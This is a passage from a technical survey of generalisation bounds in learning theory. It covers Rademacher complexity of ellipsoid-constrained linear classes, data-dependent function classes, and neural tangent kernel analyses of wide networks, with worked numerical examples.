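The substitution $\alpha=A^{1/2}w$ turns the ellipsoid into the unit ball and each input $x_i$ into $A^{-1/2}x_i$, since $w^\top x_i=\alpha^\top A^{-1/2}x_i$. The bound for the ball then applies to the transformed inputs, whose squared norms are $x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i$:

$$R_S(F_A)\ \le\ \frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i}\ =\ \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{trace}(A^{-1}\Sigma)}{n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top.$$

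The matrix $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs. Khintchine's inequality also applies here, so the complexity is at least 71% of this bound on every sample. Tulabandhula and Rudin (2014), in *Generalization Bounds for Learning with Linear, Polygonal, Quadratic and Conic Side Knowledge*, derive the upper bound by the same steps. Their lower bound is weaker by a factor of $\log n$ and by another that grows at least in proportion to $d$, so it is of little use in high dimensions.

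Let $u_j$ be the unit vectors along the axes and $b_j$ the largest weights allowed there. Then

$$\operatorname{trace}(A^{-1}\Sigma)=\sum_{j=1}^d b_j^2\lambda_j,\qquad \lambda_j=u_j^\top\Sigma u_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the mean square of the inputs' components along $u_j$, or their variance if the inputs average to zero. Each direction costs its data variance times the squared weight allowed there. Weights need to be small only where variance accumulates, which can happen in one strong direction or across a million weak ones.

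### Twenty strong directions among a million

Take $n=10{,}000$ and $d=1{,}000{,}000$. Twenty directions have a total variance of 1, and the target needs weights of norm up to 10 in them. The other 999,980 directions have a total variance of 20, but weights of norm 0.1 are enough there. A single ball that contains the target needs a radius of about 10. The table compares this ball with separate norm limits for the two groups.

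| | Strong directions | Weak directions | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| One ball of radius 10 | 0.100 | 0.447 | 0.458 |
| Limits of 10 and 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.0045 | 0.104 |

In the ball, the two groups share one norm limit, so their contributions to the complexity bound combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Under separate limits, both groups can reach their maximum at once, so their contributions add. If every training example has margin 1, the margin bound on the test error at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.96 with the ball and 0.25 with separate limits, while the parameter-counting bound is still 10.

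Almost all of the ball's Rademacher complexity comes from weights that the target does not need. If the inputs are spread evenly over the weak directions, their components there are nearly orthogonal vectors of norm $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. A weight vector of norm about $100/4.5\approx22$ in those directions would fit any labels with margin 1. The limit of 0.1 on the norm there is more than 200 times smaller. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use a similar split of the covariance for models that fit noisy labels exactly.

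### Several constraints at once

The set with separate limits is an intersection of two constraints, $w^\top A_1w\le1$ and $w^\top A_2w\le1$. Tulabandhula and Rudin bound the complexity of such a set by enclosing it in a single ellipsoid with matrix $\gamma A_1+(1-\gamma)A_2$. Every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives an ellipsoid that contains the intersection, and one can pick the $\gamma$ with the smallest trace. In the example the trace is

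$$\frac{100}{\gamma}+\frac{0.2}{1-\gamma},$$

with a minimum of 109.1 at $\gamma\approx0.96$. This gives 0.104 again.

With the best choice of $\gamma$, the bound from the enclosing ellipsoid is at most twice the true complexity. This is because the intersection contains the ellipsoid with matrix $A_1+A_2$, and the enclosing ellipsoid for $\gamma=1/2$ is the same ellipsoid enlarged by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The other factor of $\sqrt2$ comes from Khintchine's inequality.

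In the example, minimising the volume instead of the trace gives a Rademacher bound of 22, about 200 times larger than the best one. The ellipsoid of least volume has $\gamma=0.00002$, because 999,980 of the million axes are weak and volume depends equally on every axis. Tulabandhula and Rudin minimise the volume for a different bound, which is based on covering numbers (the number of small balls needed to cover the class).

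Tulabandhula and Rudin use such constraints to express side knowledge about unlabelled examples. An expert may know that two examples should receive similar predictions, that predictions should change smoothly along a sequence, or that neighbours in a graph should have similar labels. Each of these limits a quadratic function of $w$. The benefit depends on the inputs. One pair with similar labels restricts $w$ only along the difference between the two inputs, so it removes at most $B^2$ times the variance in that direction from the trace. If the variance is spread evenly over a million directions, this is at most one millionth of the total.

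A linear constraint $a^\top w\le1$, such as a known ordering of two predictions, cuts the ball with a half-space. For the signed sum $v=\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, convex duality gives

$$R_S\le\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\min_{\eta\ge0}\big(B\|v-\eta a\|+\eta\big),$$

and $\eta=0$ recovers the bound for the ball. The gain is never more than half. Reversing all the signs turns $v$ into $-v$, and for at least one of the two the best vector in the ball satisfies the constraint. Tulabandhula and Rudin define complexity with an absolute value around the sum. Under that definition the half-space changes nothing, since either the best vector or its negative always remains, so the bound is valid only without the absolute value.

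Conic constraints have the form $\|Aw\|\le a^\top w+c$, where $A$ need not be the matrix of the ellipsoid. They arise when a linear constraint must hold for a whole range of uncertain coefficients. Since $\|w\|\le B$, the right-hand side is at most $B\|a\|+c$, so the norm of $w$ is at most $(B\|a\|+c)/\lambda_{\min}(A)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. Tulabandhula and Rudin's bound for several cones averages these limits and uses the result if it is below $B$. This only shrinks the ball and doesn't depend on the direction in which the cone points. In their two-dimensional example with $B=3$, a tighter cone shrinks the set, but the new limit is 4.7, which is above $B$, so the bound doesn't change.

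### Local Rademacher complexity and effective dimension

Another of Tulabandhula and Rudin's constraints limits the sum of squared predictions on unlabelled examples. If those examples come from the same distribution as the training inputs, this approximately limits the output variance, $w^\top\Sigma w\le r$. Local Rademacher complexity uses such a limit. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, motivate it by noting that a learning algorithm will probably pick a function with small error and so use only a small part of the class. A bound based on the complexity of the whole class cannot give a rate better than $1/\sqrt n$, which is too slow for some problems.

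Let $\lambda_j$ now be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. For the functions that satisfy both $\|w\|\le B$ and $w^\top\Sigma w\le r$,

$$R_S\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac2n\sum_j\min(r,\,B^2\lambda_j)}.$$

The enclosing ellipsoid with $\gamma=1/2$ gives a quick proof. Its matrix is $\frac12(I/B^2+\Sigma/r)$, so direction $j$ contributes

$$\frac{2}{1/(B^2\lambda_j)+1/r}\ \le\ 2\min(r,\,B^2\lambda_j)$$

to the trace. The ellipsoid inside the intersection gives a lower bound of $\frac12\sqrt{\sum_j\min(r,B^2\lambda_j)/n}$, so the sum determines the complexity up to a constant factor. Bartlett and colleagues prove the upper bound differently, by treating the strongest $h$ directions separately from the rest and optimising over $h$. They also state a version for the eigenvalues of the true distribution, which Mendelson had proved in 2002.

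These results extend to kernel methods, which fit linear functions of features that may have infinitely many coordinates. In *On the Performance of Kernel Classes*, Mendelson (2003) used sharp bounds of this kind to estimate how well a function with minimal training error performs. In practice only the eigenvalues of the sample are known. *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (2007) relates these to the eigenvalues of the distribution, so the sample eigenvalues can be used in their place.

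Dividing the sum by $r$ gives an effective dimension,

$$k(r)=\sum_j\min\Big(1,\frac{B^2\lambda_j}{r}\Big),\qquad R_S\le\sqrt r\,\sqrt{\frac{2k(r)}{n}}.$$

A direction counts fully if the allowed weights can produce an output variance of $r$ along it alone, and as a fraction otherwise. The bound has the same form as a parameter-counting bound, with $k(r)$ in place of $d$ and $\sqrt r$ as the scale of the outputs.

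In the example, suppose that $\Sigma$ has equal eigenvalues within each group, and let $r=1$. With the ball of radius 10, $B^2\lambda_j$ is 5 for a strong direction and 0.002 for a weak one. The strong directions together contribute 20 to the effective dimension and the weak ones 2,000, for a total of 2,020. Limiting the output variance does not improve the bound here, because the factor 2 makes the local bound 0.64, above the earlier 0.46.

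When the norm limit is an ellipsoid whose axes are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, $b_j^2$ replaces $B^2$. With $b_j=10$ in the strong directions and $b_j=0.1$ in the weak ones, the effective dimension falls to 20.2 and the local bound to 0.064. The variance limit constrains only the strong directions, so the weak ones need a separate norm limit.

Local complexity gives an error bound through a radius $r$ that equals the complexity at $r$, apart from constants. Suppose the loss is squared error and the class is convex and bounded. A function with test error close to the best in the class must then also be close to the best function in mean square, so a first bound on the excess error confines the learned function to a smaller part of the class. That part has lower complexity, which gives a better bound, and repeating the argument brings the bound down to $r$. With $k$ strong directions and a negligible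 remainder, the equation is $r=\sqrt{kr/n}$ and the solution is $k/n$. For $k=20$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.002, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}=0.045$. Starting 10,000 times too high, the iteration comes within 1% of the solution after ten steps.

For weights and inputs of norm at most 1, Bartlett and colleagues obtain a radius of order

$$\min_{h}\left(\frac hn+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j>h}\lambda_j}\right).$$

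The formula counts the $h$ strongest directions and applies a norm bound to the others. With $h=0$ it is at most $1/\sqrt n$. If the eigenvalues are $1/2,1/4,1/8,\dots$ and $n=10{,}000$, the best choice is $h=10$, which lowers the value from 0.01 to 0.0013. The improvement is more in the rate than in the numerical value of the bound, because the theorem behind it contains a factor of 705, which alone would raise 0.0013 to 0.92. According to the paper, there is no reason to think this constant is optimal, and without further assumptions localisation does not improve the rate when even the best function in the class has a positive error.

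The effective dimension can also depend on where the target lies. In *From Gauss to Kolmogorov*, Wei, Fang and Wainwright (2018) study least squares over an ellipsoid with Gaussian noise. They take the part of the ellipsoid within distance $\delta$ of a given target and find the smallest number of dimensions needed to approximate it to within $0.9\delta$. A target near the narrow end of the ellipsoid has less room around it than one near the centre, so it is easier to estimate. For the ellipsoids that describe functions with one square-integrable derivative, the error falls like $n^{-2/3}$ for the worst targets and like $n^{-4/5}$ for favourable ones. Ignoring constants, these rates are 0.0022 and 0.0006 at $n=10{,}000$.

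### Small compared with what?

These ellipsoids are all centred at zero, but the bounds do not require this, because the random signs average out any fixed function added to the whole class. Subtracting a fixed $w_0$ before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound proportional to the largest distance from $w_0$ to any point in the weight set, which for the best $w_0$ is the set's radius. The usual derivation omits this step and gives a bound proportional to the largest norm in the set, which suggests that low-norm functions are easy to learn and high-norm functions hard. On this basis, Ebtekar and colleagues call that intuition incorrect and an artefact of the proof.

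For instance, suppose the weight set is a ball of radius 0.1 around a vector of norm 1,000, the inputs have norm 1, and $n=10{,}000$. The usual bound is about 10, but the complexity is the same as for an equal ball around zero, which is at most 0.001.

Other complexity measures behave the same way. The VC dimension of a class doesn't change if we flip every classifier's output on the same fixed set of inputs, because the flip only permutes the possible labellings. PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution over predictors chosen before training with one chosen afterwards, and they don't change if the same invertible map transforms both. Algorithmic stability measures how much the predictions change when one training example is removed, whatever the predictions are.

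The argument shows that small norm alone cannot explain why a learned function predicts well. Norm limits are still not all equivalent, because stretching an ellipsoid or rotating it relative to the inputs changes $\operatorname{trace}(A^{-1}\Sigma)$. "Small" therefore has to mean a short distance from a chosen centre, with each direction weighted by the variance of the inputs along it. This definition does not use the labels, so if the target in the example needed weights of norm 10 in the weak directions, the ellipsoid would still have a complexity of about 0.10 but would fit badly.

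### What it costs to choose the class from the data

The bound can fail if the centre and axes are chosen after training to suit the labels. Suppose 10,000 orthogonal inputs of norm 1 are labelled by fair coin flips. The vector $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$ has norm 100 and fits every label with margin 1. We can choose an ellipsoid so thin that it is just the segment from $-w$ to $w$. The variance of the inputs along $w$ is $1/10{,}000$ and the squared weight is 10,000, so the trace is 1 and the complexity bound is 0.01. The margin bound would then limit the test error to 0.06, but no classifier can do better than 0.5 on coin flips. Choosing the centre from the labels gives an even simpler example, since a ball of radius zero around $w$ has complexity 0.

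In the modulo 19 example from Ebtekar and colleagues, the small class built around the cubic part $x^3-4x^2$ depends on the training data. The cubic part comes from $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, which equals $x$ only at the training inputs 4, 8 and 11. At 0, its value is 9 instead of 0.

Choosing the axes from the training inputs without the labels is safer but can still fail. If every label is $+1$, a function that returns $+1$ on the training inputs and $-1$ elsewhere can be built from the inputs alone, and it is wrong on every new input. Estimating the axes from a separate unlabelled sample avoids this problem.

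The proof fails at the symmetrisation step if the class depends on the sample, because exchanging a training example for a ghost example then changes the class as well as the sign of one term. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) notes that the lemma behind the fixed-class theorem fails for this reason, and uses PAC-Bayes methods to repair it.

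The simplest remedy is to fix a finite list of candidate limits in advance, like the grid of radii for balls. The only change to the bound is a larger confidence term. In the example, twenty possible limits for each of the two groups make 400 candidates and raise the term from 0.041 to 0.066. Using the data to choose which 20 of a million fixed coordinates get the large limit raises it further, to 0.33, because there are about $10^{101.6}$ possible choices.

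When the ellipsoid can vary continuously with the data, one can compute the complexity of the union of all the ellipsoids. Let $T$ be a cap on the trace. If the axes are fixed but all the $b_j$ may depend on the data, the union is, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the set of weights with $\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}\,|w_j|\le\sqrt T$. This is an $\ell_1$ ball in rescaled coordinates, so its complexity contains the factor $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}$. If the axes may also depend on the data, every $w$ with $w^\top\Sigma w\le T$ belongs to some thin ellipsoid along $w$. When the inputs are linearly independent, this union contains weights that match any signs perfectly. The table uses $T=100.2$, the trace for the ellipsoid with $b_j=10$ and $b_j=0.1$.

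| What the data may choose | Complexity bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $\sqrt{T/n}$ | 0.10 |
| The limits $b_j$ along fixed axes | $\sqrt{2T\ln(2d)/n}$ | 0.54 |
| The limits and the axes | $\sqrt T$ | 10 |

Separate limits tighten the bound, but choosing a million of them from the data loosens it by more, so the result is worse than the 0.46 from a single ball. If the axes are also chosen from the data, the bound no longer depends on $n$.

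Using the data to choose an ellipsoid loosens the bound less when there are fewer alternatives. In kernel learning, the algorithm receives $p$ kernels, each of which defines an ellipsoid, and chooses a weighted average of them. The bound in *New Generalization Bounds for Learning Kernels* (2009) depends on $p$ only through $\log p$, whereas an earlier bound for the same problem was multiplicative in $p$. *Regularization Techniques for Learning with Matrices* (2009) also obtains a logarithmic dependence, by rewriting the problem as a linear one with a norm that sums the lengths of groups of weights.

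A class may also depend on the training data if changing one example changes the class only slightly. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*, call a family of classes $\beta$-stable if, when one training example changes, every function in the old class has a counterpart in the new one whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ at every point. Their bound multiplies the confidence term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ by $1+2\beta n$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the product is 0.037 if $\beta=1/n$, but if $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ it is 2.5, which makes the bound vacuous.

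Foster and colleagues use a version of Rademacher complexity in which the random signs also determine which examples the class is built from. The contribution of a data-dependent centre $w_0$ then no longer averages to zero. If $w_0$ moves by at most $c/n$ when one example changes, however, it adds at most $cC/(2n)$ to the complexity, where $C$ bounds the norm of the inputs. A centre fitted to the labels can move much further. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) gives a bound with a parameter $J$, which reduces to the classical bound for a fixed class at $J=n$ and to a stability bound for a single learned function at $J=1$.

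A neural network's random starting weights can be used as the centre without this correction. They also determine the directions in which the linear part of the network varies most.

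## The linear part of a wide network

Training moves the weights from $W_0$ to $W_0+U$, and the linear part of the output is the inner product of $U$ with the network's gradient at $W_0$. Once the random starting weights are drawn, this gradient is a fixed feature map of the input, so the bounds for linear functions apply directly.

### The gradient as a feature map

Let $g(x)$ be the vector of all $p$ partial derivatives of $f(x;W)$ at $W_0$. For the two-layer network it has $m$ blocks of $d$ coordinates, and the $j$-th block is $\frac1{\sqrt m}a_j\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x)\,x$. If $u$ is the matrix $U$ written as one long vector, the linear part is $u^\top g(x)$. The NTK is the inner product of two such gradients. On the sample it gives an $n\times n$ matrix $K$ with entries

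$$K_{ik}=g(x_i)^\top g(x_k)=x_i^\top x_k\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j^2\,\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x_i)\,\varphi'(w_j^{0\top}x_k).$$

Limit the weight change to $\|U\|_F=\|u\|\le B$. The bound for the Euclidean ball, with $g(x_i)$ in place of $x_i$, becomes

$$R_S(\text{linear part})\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|g(x_i)\|^2}=\frac{B\sqrt{\operatorname{trace}(K)}}{n}.$$

The same substitution works in the ellipsoid bound.

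Neither $m$ nor $p$ appears in the formula. Doubling the width doubles the number of coordinates of $g(x)$, but the factor $1/\sqrt m$ halves their squares. With inputs of norm 1, output weights of $\pm1$ and $|\varphi'|\le1$, the trace is at most $n$ and the complexity at most $B/\sqrt n$ at every width. For ReLU, about half of the units are active on any input, so the trace is close to $n/2$ and the complexity bound is close to $B/\sqrt{2n}$. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves the ReLU version. With 10,000 units, the trace exceeds $0.514n$ with probability at most 0.025. If the output weights also change and the starting weights are standard normal, the trace roughly doubles, to about $n$.

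The bound is useful only if $B$ is small. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) cites the empirical observation that gradient descent moves the weights by much less than their norm. Standard normal starting weights with $d=784$ and $m=10{,}000$ have a Frobenius norm of about 2,800, so a ball around zero that contained them would be far too large.

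### How far the weights must move to fit the labels

Suppose the network's output starts at zero. Let $G$ be the $p\times n$ matrix with columns $g(x_i)$, so that $K=G^\top G$. Fitting the labels $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ with the linear part means solving $G^\top u=y$. If $K$ is invertible, one solution is

$$u=GK^{-1}y,\qquad \|u\|^2=y^\top K^{-1}GᵀGK^{-1}y=y^\top K^{-1}y.$$

The shortest solution is the one that is a combination of the vectors $g(x_i)$, because any other solution differs from it by a vector orthogonal to every $g(x_i)$, which only adds length. The required distance from initialisation is therefore the length of this solution, $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$. Gradient descent on the linear part finds it because each step is also a combination of these vectors.

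Let $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of $K$. Then

$$y^\top K^{-1}y=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues need little movement, and labels along the others need much more. If the labels are fair coin flips, each $(v_i^\top y)^2$ has mean 1, so the expected squared distance is $\sum_i1/\lambda_i$. Using this value for $B^2$ in the complexity bound gives

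$$\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_i\frac1{\lambda_i}}\ \ge\ 1,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. No choice of kernel gives a useful bound for random labels.

Suppose $n=10{,}000$ and the trace is 5,000. Twenty eigenvalues equal 125, and the other 9,980 split the remaining 2,500 equally, at about 0.25 each. Suppose also that the true labels are $\pm1$ and lie in the span of the eigenvectors with the twenty large eigenvalues. If a share $\rho$ of the labels is replaced with coin flips, the new labels are $(1-\rho)y$ plus noise of variance $1-(1-\rho)^2$, and nearly all of that noise lies along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The last column of the table is twice the complexity bound, which is what the complexity term adds to the bound on the gap for a 1-Lipschitz loss.

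| Labels replaced by coin flips | Distance the weights must move | Twice the complexity bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 41 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 87 | 1.24 |
| All | 200 | 2.82 |

A few wrong labels are enough to make the bound vacuous if training fits them exactly.

The same eigenvalues determine the speed of training. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent on the squared error multiplies the unfitted part of the labels along $v_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda_i$ at each step. At $\eta=1/125$, it fits the strong directions in one step but takes about 350 steps to halve the error in the weak ones.

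### The label-dependent bound for ReLU networks

Arora and colleagues turn this calculation into a guarantee for a trained ReLU network. They fix the output weights at $\pm1$, draw the hidden weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\kappa$, and assume inputs of norm 1 and labels between $-1$ and $1$. As the width grows, $K$ approaches the matrix $H$ with entries

$$H_{ik}=\frac{x_i^\top x_k\,\big(\pi-\arccos(x_i^\top x_k)\big)}{2\pi}.$$

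Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. Let the loss be 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, between 0 and 1, and zero for an exact prediction. For small enough $\kappa$ and large enough $m$, gradient descent run for long enough reaches, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a network with

$$L(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n}}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/(\lambda_0\delta))}{n}}\right).$$

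The first term is twice $B/\sqrt{2n}$ with $B=\sqrt{y^\top H^{-1}y}$. Since $B$ depends on the labels, the proof uses a grid of radii 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the labels are $\pm1$, the same expression bounds the classification error. One can compute the first term from the training data without training a network.

The theorem applies only to extremely wide networks. It requires $\kappa$ of order $\lambda_0\delta/n$, and the convergence result it relies on requires $m$ of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\kappa^2\delta^3)$. Together, these conditions require a width of at least order $n^8/\lambda_0^6$, ignoring the dependence on $\delta$. Because $\lambda_0$ cannot exceed the average eigenvalue of 1/2, a network trained on 10,000 examples needs more than $10^{33}$ units, ignoring constants.

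Arora and colleagues tested the formula on networks with 10,000 units, far outside the range of the proof. They trained on 10,000 images from the first two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and did the same for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the network has 7.84 million trainable parameters and $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 28. True labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors of $H$, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them, and training on random labels was slower. When they randomised a growing share of the training and test labels, $\sqrt{2y^\top H^{-1}y/n}$ rose almost in step with the test error, whereas a parameter-counting bound would not have changed.

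Expanding the kernel shows which targets need little movement. With $t=x_i^\top x_k$,

$$\frac{t(\pi-\arccos t)}{2\pi}=\frac t4+\frac1{2\pi}\Big(t^2+\frac{t^4}6+\frac{3t^6}{40}+\cdots\Big).$$

A term $c_qt^q$ of the kernel corresponds to features that are $\sqrt{c_q}$ times the products of $q$ input coordinates. To represent $(\beta^\top x)^q$, the weights on these features need norm $\|\beta\|^q/\sqrt{c_q}$. This norm is $2\|\beta\|$ for a linear target and about $2.5\|\beta\|^2$ for a square. The theorem of Arora and colleagues has the simpler factor $3q$ and covers only $q=1$ and even $q$, because the kernel has no odd powers above the first. For a quadratic target $x^\top Ax$, they sum the bounds for the eigenvectors of $A$ and get a multiple of its nuclear norm. Calculating the norm directly gives about $2.5\|A\|_F$, and $\|A\|_F$ is never larger than the nuclear norm.

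These distances do not depend on $n$, so the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed target. But as with linear functions, the bound depends on the dimension if inputs of norm 1 are spread evenly over $d$ directions. A linear target with outputs of order 1 then needs $\|\beta\|$ of order $\sqrt d$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. A square needs $\|\beta\|^2$ of order $d$, so the bound is vacuous until $n$ is of order $d^2$. This dependence on dimension is a proven disadvantage of the linear part on the noisy 2-XOR problem, whose target is quadratic in two coordinates.

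### Information and nuisance directions

Fitting every label exactly requires a large change in the weights because it involves dividing by the small eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Oymak, Fabian and colleagues (2019) avoid this division in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks via Harnessing the Low-rank Structure*. Their network has $c$ outputs, one per class, and its Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose $nc$ rows are the gradients of each output on each example. The squared singular values of $J$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. A cutoff $\alpha$ splits the space of labels into an information space, spanned by the singular directions of $J$ whose singular values are at least $\alpha$, and a nuisance space, spanned by the rest.

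Let $y_N$ be the part of the labels in the nuisance space, and let

$$D^2=\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge\alpha}\frac{(v_i^\top y)^2}{s_i^2}$$

be the squared distance needed to fit the rest, where $s_i$ are the singular values and $v_i$ the matching directions. The theorem assumes a smooth activation with first and second derivatives of at most $b$. It takes $J$ from the expected kernel at random initialisation and stops gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to $\Gamma/\alpha^2$. The test classification error is then, with high probability, at most

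$$\frac{2\|y_N\|}{\sqrt n}+\frac{12b\sqrt c}{\sqrt n}\Big(D+\frac\Gamma\alpha\|y_N\|\Big)$$

plus smaller terms. The first term comes from labels that training has not fitted, and the second from the distance the weights have moved. A lower cutoff reduces the first term but increases $D$. If the cutoff lies below every singular value, the nuisance part disappears and $D^2$ becomes $y^\top K^{-1}y$ again.

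If a suitably rescaled cutoff $\bar\alpha$ stays constant, the required width grows only like $\log n$. The width $m$ must be of order $\Gamma^4\log n/(\zeta^4\bar\alpha^8)$, where $\zeta$ is a precision that also adds at least $12\zeta$ to the error bound. Keeping that addition to 0.12 requires $\zeta\le 0.01$, which contributes a factor of at least 100 million to the width. The main term of the bound, $12D/\sqrt n$, is also large because of its constant. It is 1.07 in the example with twenty strong directions and no wrong labels, so the theorem is more useful for explaining a trend than for predicting the error.

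Oymak and colleagues also analyse a case where the split is exact. The inputs come from $c$ classes, each made up of $C$ tight clusters with a spread of at most $c/n$. If the cluster centres are well separated, the error bound is of order $\sqrt{c^2C/n}$. The required width does not depend on $n$, but it grows like $c^8C^4$, which is about 105,000 for three classes with two clusters each.

They measured the split on ResNet20, an image network with 270,000 parameters, using 9,999 CIFAR-10 images from three classes. The Jacobian had tens of large singular values and many small ones. They took the top 50 of about 30,000 directions as the information space and computed how much of the label vector lies in it. The table gives the squared shares.

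| Training labels | Starting Jacobian | Trained Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52% | 97% |
| Half changed to a wrong class | 34% | 56% |

Part of each figure doesn't depend on the images, because a label vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the other two has a third of its squared length along the constant vector, whatever the labels are. The constant vector and the correct class account for 37.5% of the squared length of the half-corrupted labels, so the 34% at the start is close to the most that clean structure could contribute. The rise to 56% after training suggests that the Jacobian had partly adapted to the wrong labels.

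With half the labels wrong, the test error was lowest after about 100 of the 800 epochs and then rose. During the rise, the error in the information space stayed stable while the error in the nuisance space grew. With correct labels, the errors in both spaces fell together. This agrees with the eigenvalue account, in which training fits the useful directions first and the noise later.

Oymak and colleagues have a second theorem for arbitrary starting weights, and they suggest restarting the analysis from a partly trained network, whose Jacobian fits the labels better. The bound needs no correction if that network was pretrained on other data, but it does if the network was trained on the same examples, because the function class then depends on the data.

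### Why a wide network stays close to its linear part

The bounds for the linear part carry over to the network only if the rest of the expansion is small. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network also appears in the gradient for each hidden unit. For inputs of norm 1 and a vector $r$ of prediction errors, the gradient of $\frac12\|r\|^2$ with respect to $w_j$ has norm at most $\sqrt{n/m}\,\|r\|$. If $\|r\|$ decays exponentially at a rate proportional to $\lambda_0$, adding up the steps gives

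$$\|u_j\|\le\frac{4\sqrt n\,\|r(0)\|}{\lambda_0\sqrt m},$$

so each unit moves by at most $\tau/\sqrt m$ for some $\tau$ that does not depend on $m$.

Suppose that $|\varphi'|$ and $|\varphi''|$ are at most 1. The linear part is a sum of $m$ terms, each at most $\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac\tau{\sqrt m}$, so it can reach $\tau$ at any width. By Taylor's theorem, everything beyond the linear part is at most

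$$\frac1{2\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m(u_j^\top x)^2\ \le\ \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{2\sqrt m}\ \le\ \frac{\tau^2}{2\sqrt m},$$

which vanishes as the width grows. Many tiny changes add up in the linear part, but their squares are too small to matter.

The required width depends on the labels. Using the distances in the coin-flip table, keeping the remainder below 0.1 requires a width of 160,000 for the true labels and about 40 billion for random ones. These are worst-case figures because they don't account for the partial cancellation between terms whose output weights have opposite signs.

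ReLU has no second derivative to bound, so Arora and colleagues count the units that can switch on or off. If no unit's weights move by more than $R$, only units with $|w_j^{0\top}x|\le R$ can switch, and the expected fraction of such units is at most $0.8R/\kappa$. Each unit that switches adds an error of at most $2R/\sqrt m$. The expected total error is therefore of order $R^2\sqrt m/\kappa$, which again falls like $1/\sqrt m$ when $R$ does.

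The errors decay quickly only if the kernel stays near its starting value, which requires the units to move little, which in turn requires the errors to decay quickly. The standard way to avoid this circularity is to consider the first time the kernel drifts too far. Until then, the errors decay fast enough to keep the units near their starting points, so the kernel never drifts that far. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) proves the whole argument in Lean 4 for smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, with training in continuous time. The proof duplicates each hidden unit with the opposite output weight so that the network's initial output is zero.

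Zhu also computed the widths that this theorem requires. For tanh and a failure probability of 0.01, 16 examples in 8 dimensions need between $2.5\cdot10^{15}$ and $5.4\cdot10^{15}$ units, and 32 examples in 16 dimensions need between $10^{16}$ and $5.5\cdot10^{16}$. Nearly all of this width is used to control the drift of the kernel during training, since a few hundred million units are enough to bring the starting kernel close to its expected value. The proof shows that these widths are sufficient but does not show that they are necessary.

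The proof depends on measuring movement with the Euclidean norm. If every unit could move by a fixed amount, however small, the quadratic terms could add up to order $\sqrt m$. Zhu found this problem while formalising the error estimate, because informal proofs often don't state which norm they use.

The scaling of the layers determines which features dominate the linear part. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties*, train both layers of a ReLU network without the factor $1/\sqrt m$, starting from output weights of $\pm\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, training changes the network's output almost entirely through the output weights, and the network stays close, at every input and at every time, to a model with fixed hidden weights. With $\beta=1/\sqrt m$, the difference between the two falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

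This closeness can be a disadvantage, because a very wide network trained near its starting point inherits the limits of its fixed features. E and colleagues prove that, for some targets that a two-layer network with small norm can represent, the error of the fixed-feature model is at least of order $1/(d\,n^{1/d})$, however long it trains. At $d=20$, going from one example to a million only halves this lower bound. Choosing the weights of both layers with a suitable norm penalty gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ for the same targets, up to logarithmic factors.

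### Where the approximation fails

The argument fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, even in wide networks. If every label puts probability 1 on a single class, the loss approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, so the weights never settle near $W_0$. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows this in a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units, trained on six points for 10,000 epochs. The kernel agreed well with its infinite-width limit at the start but diverged during training.

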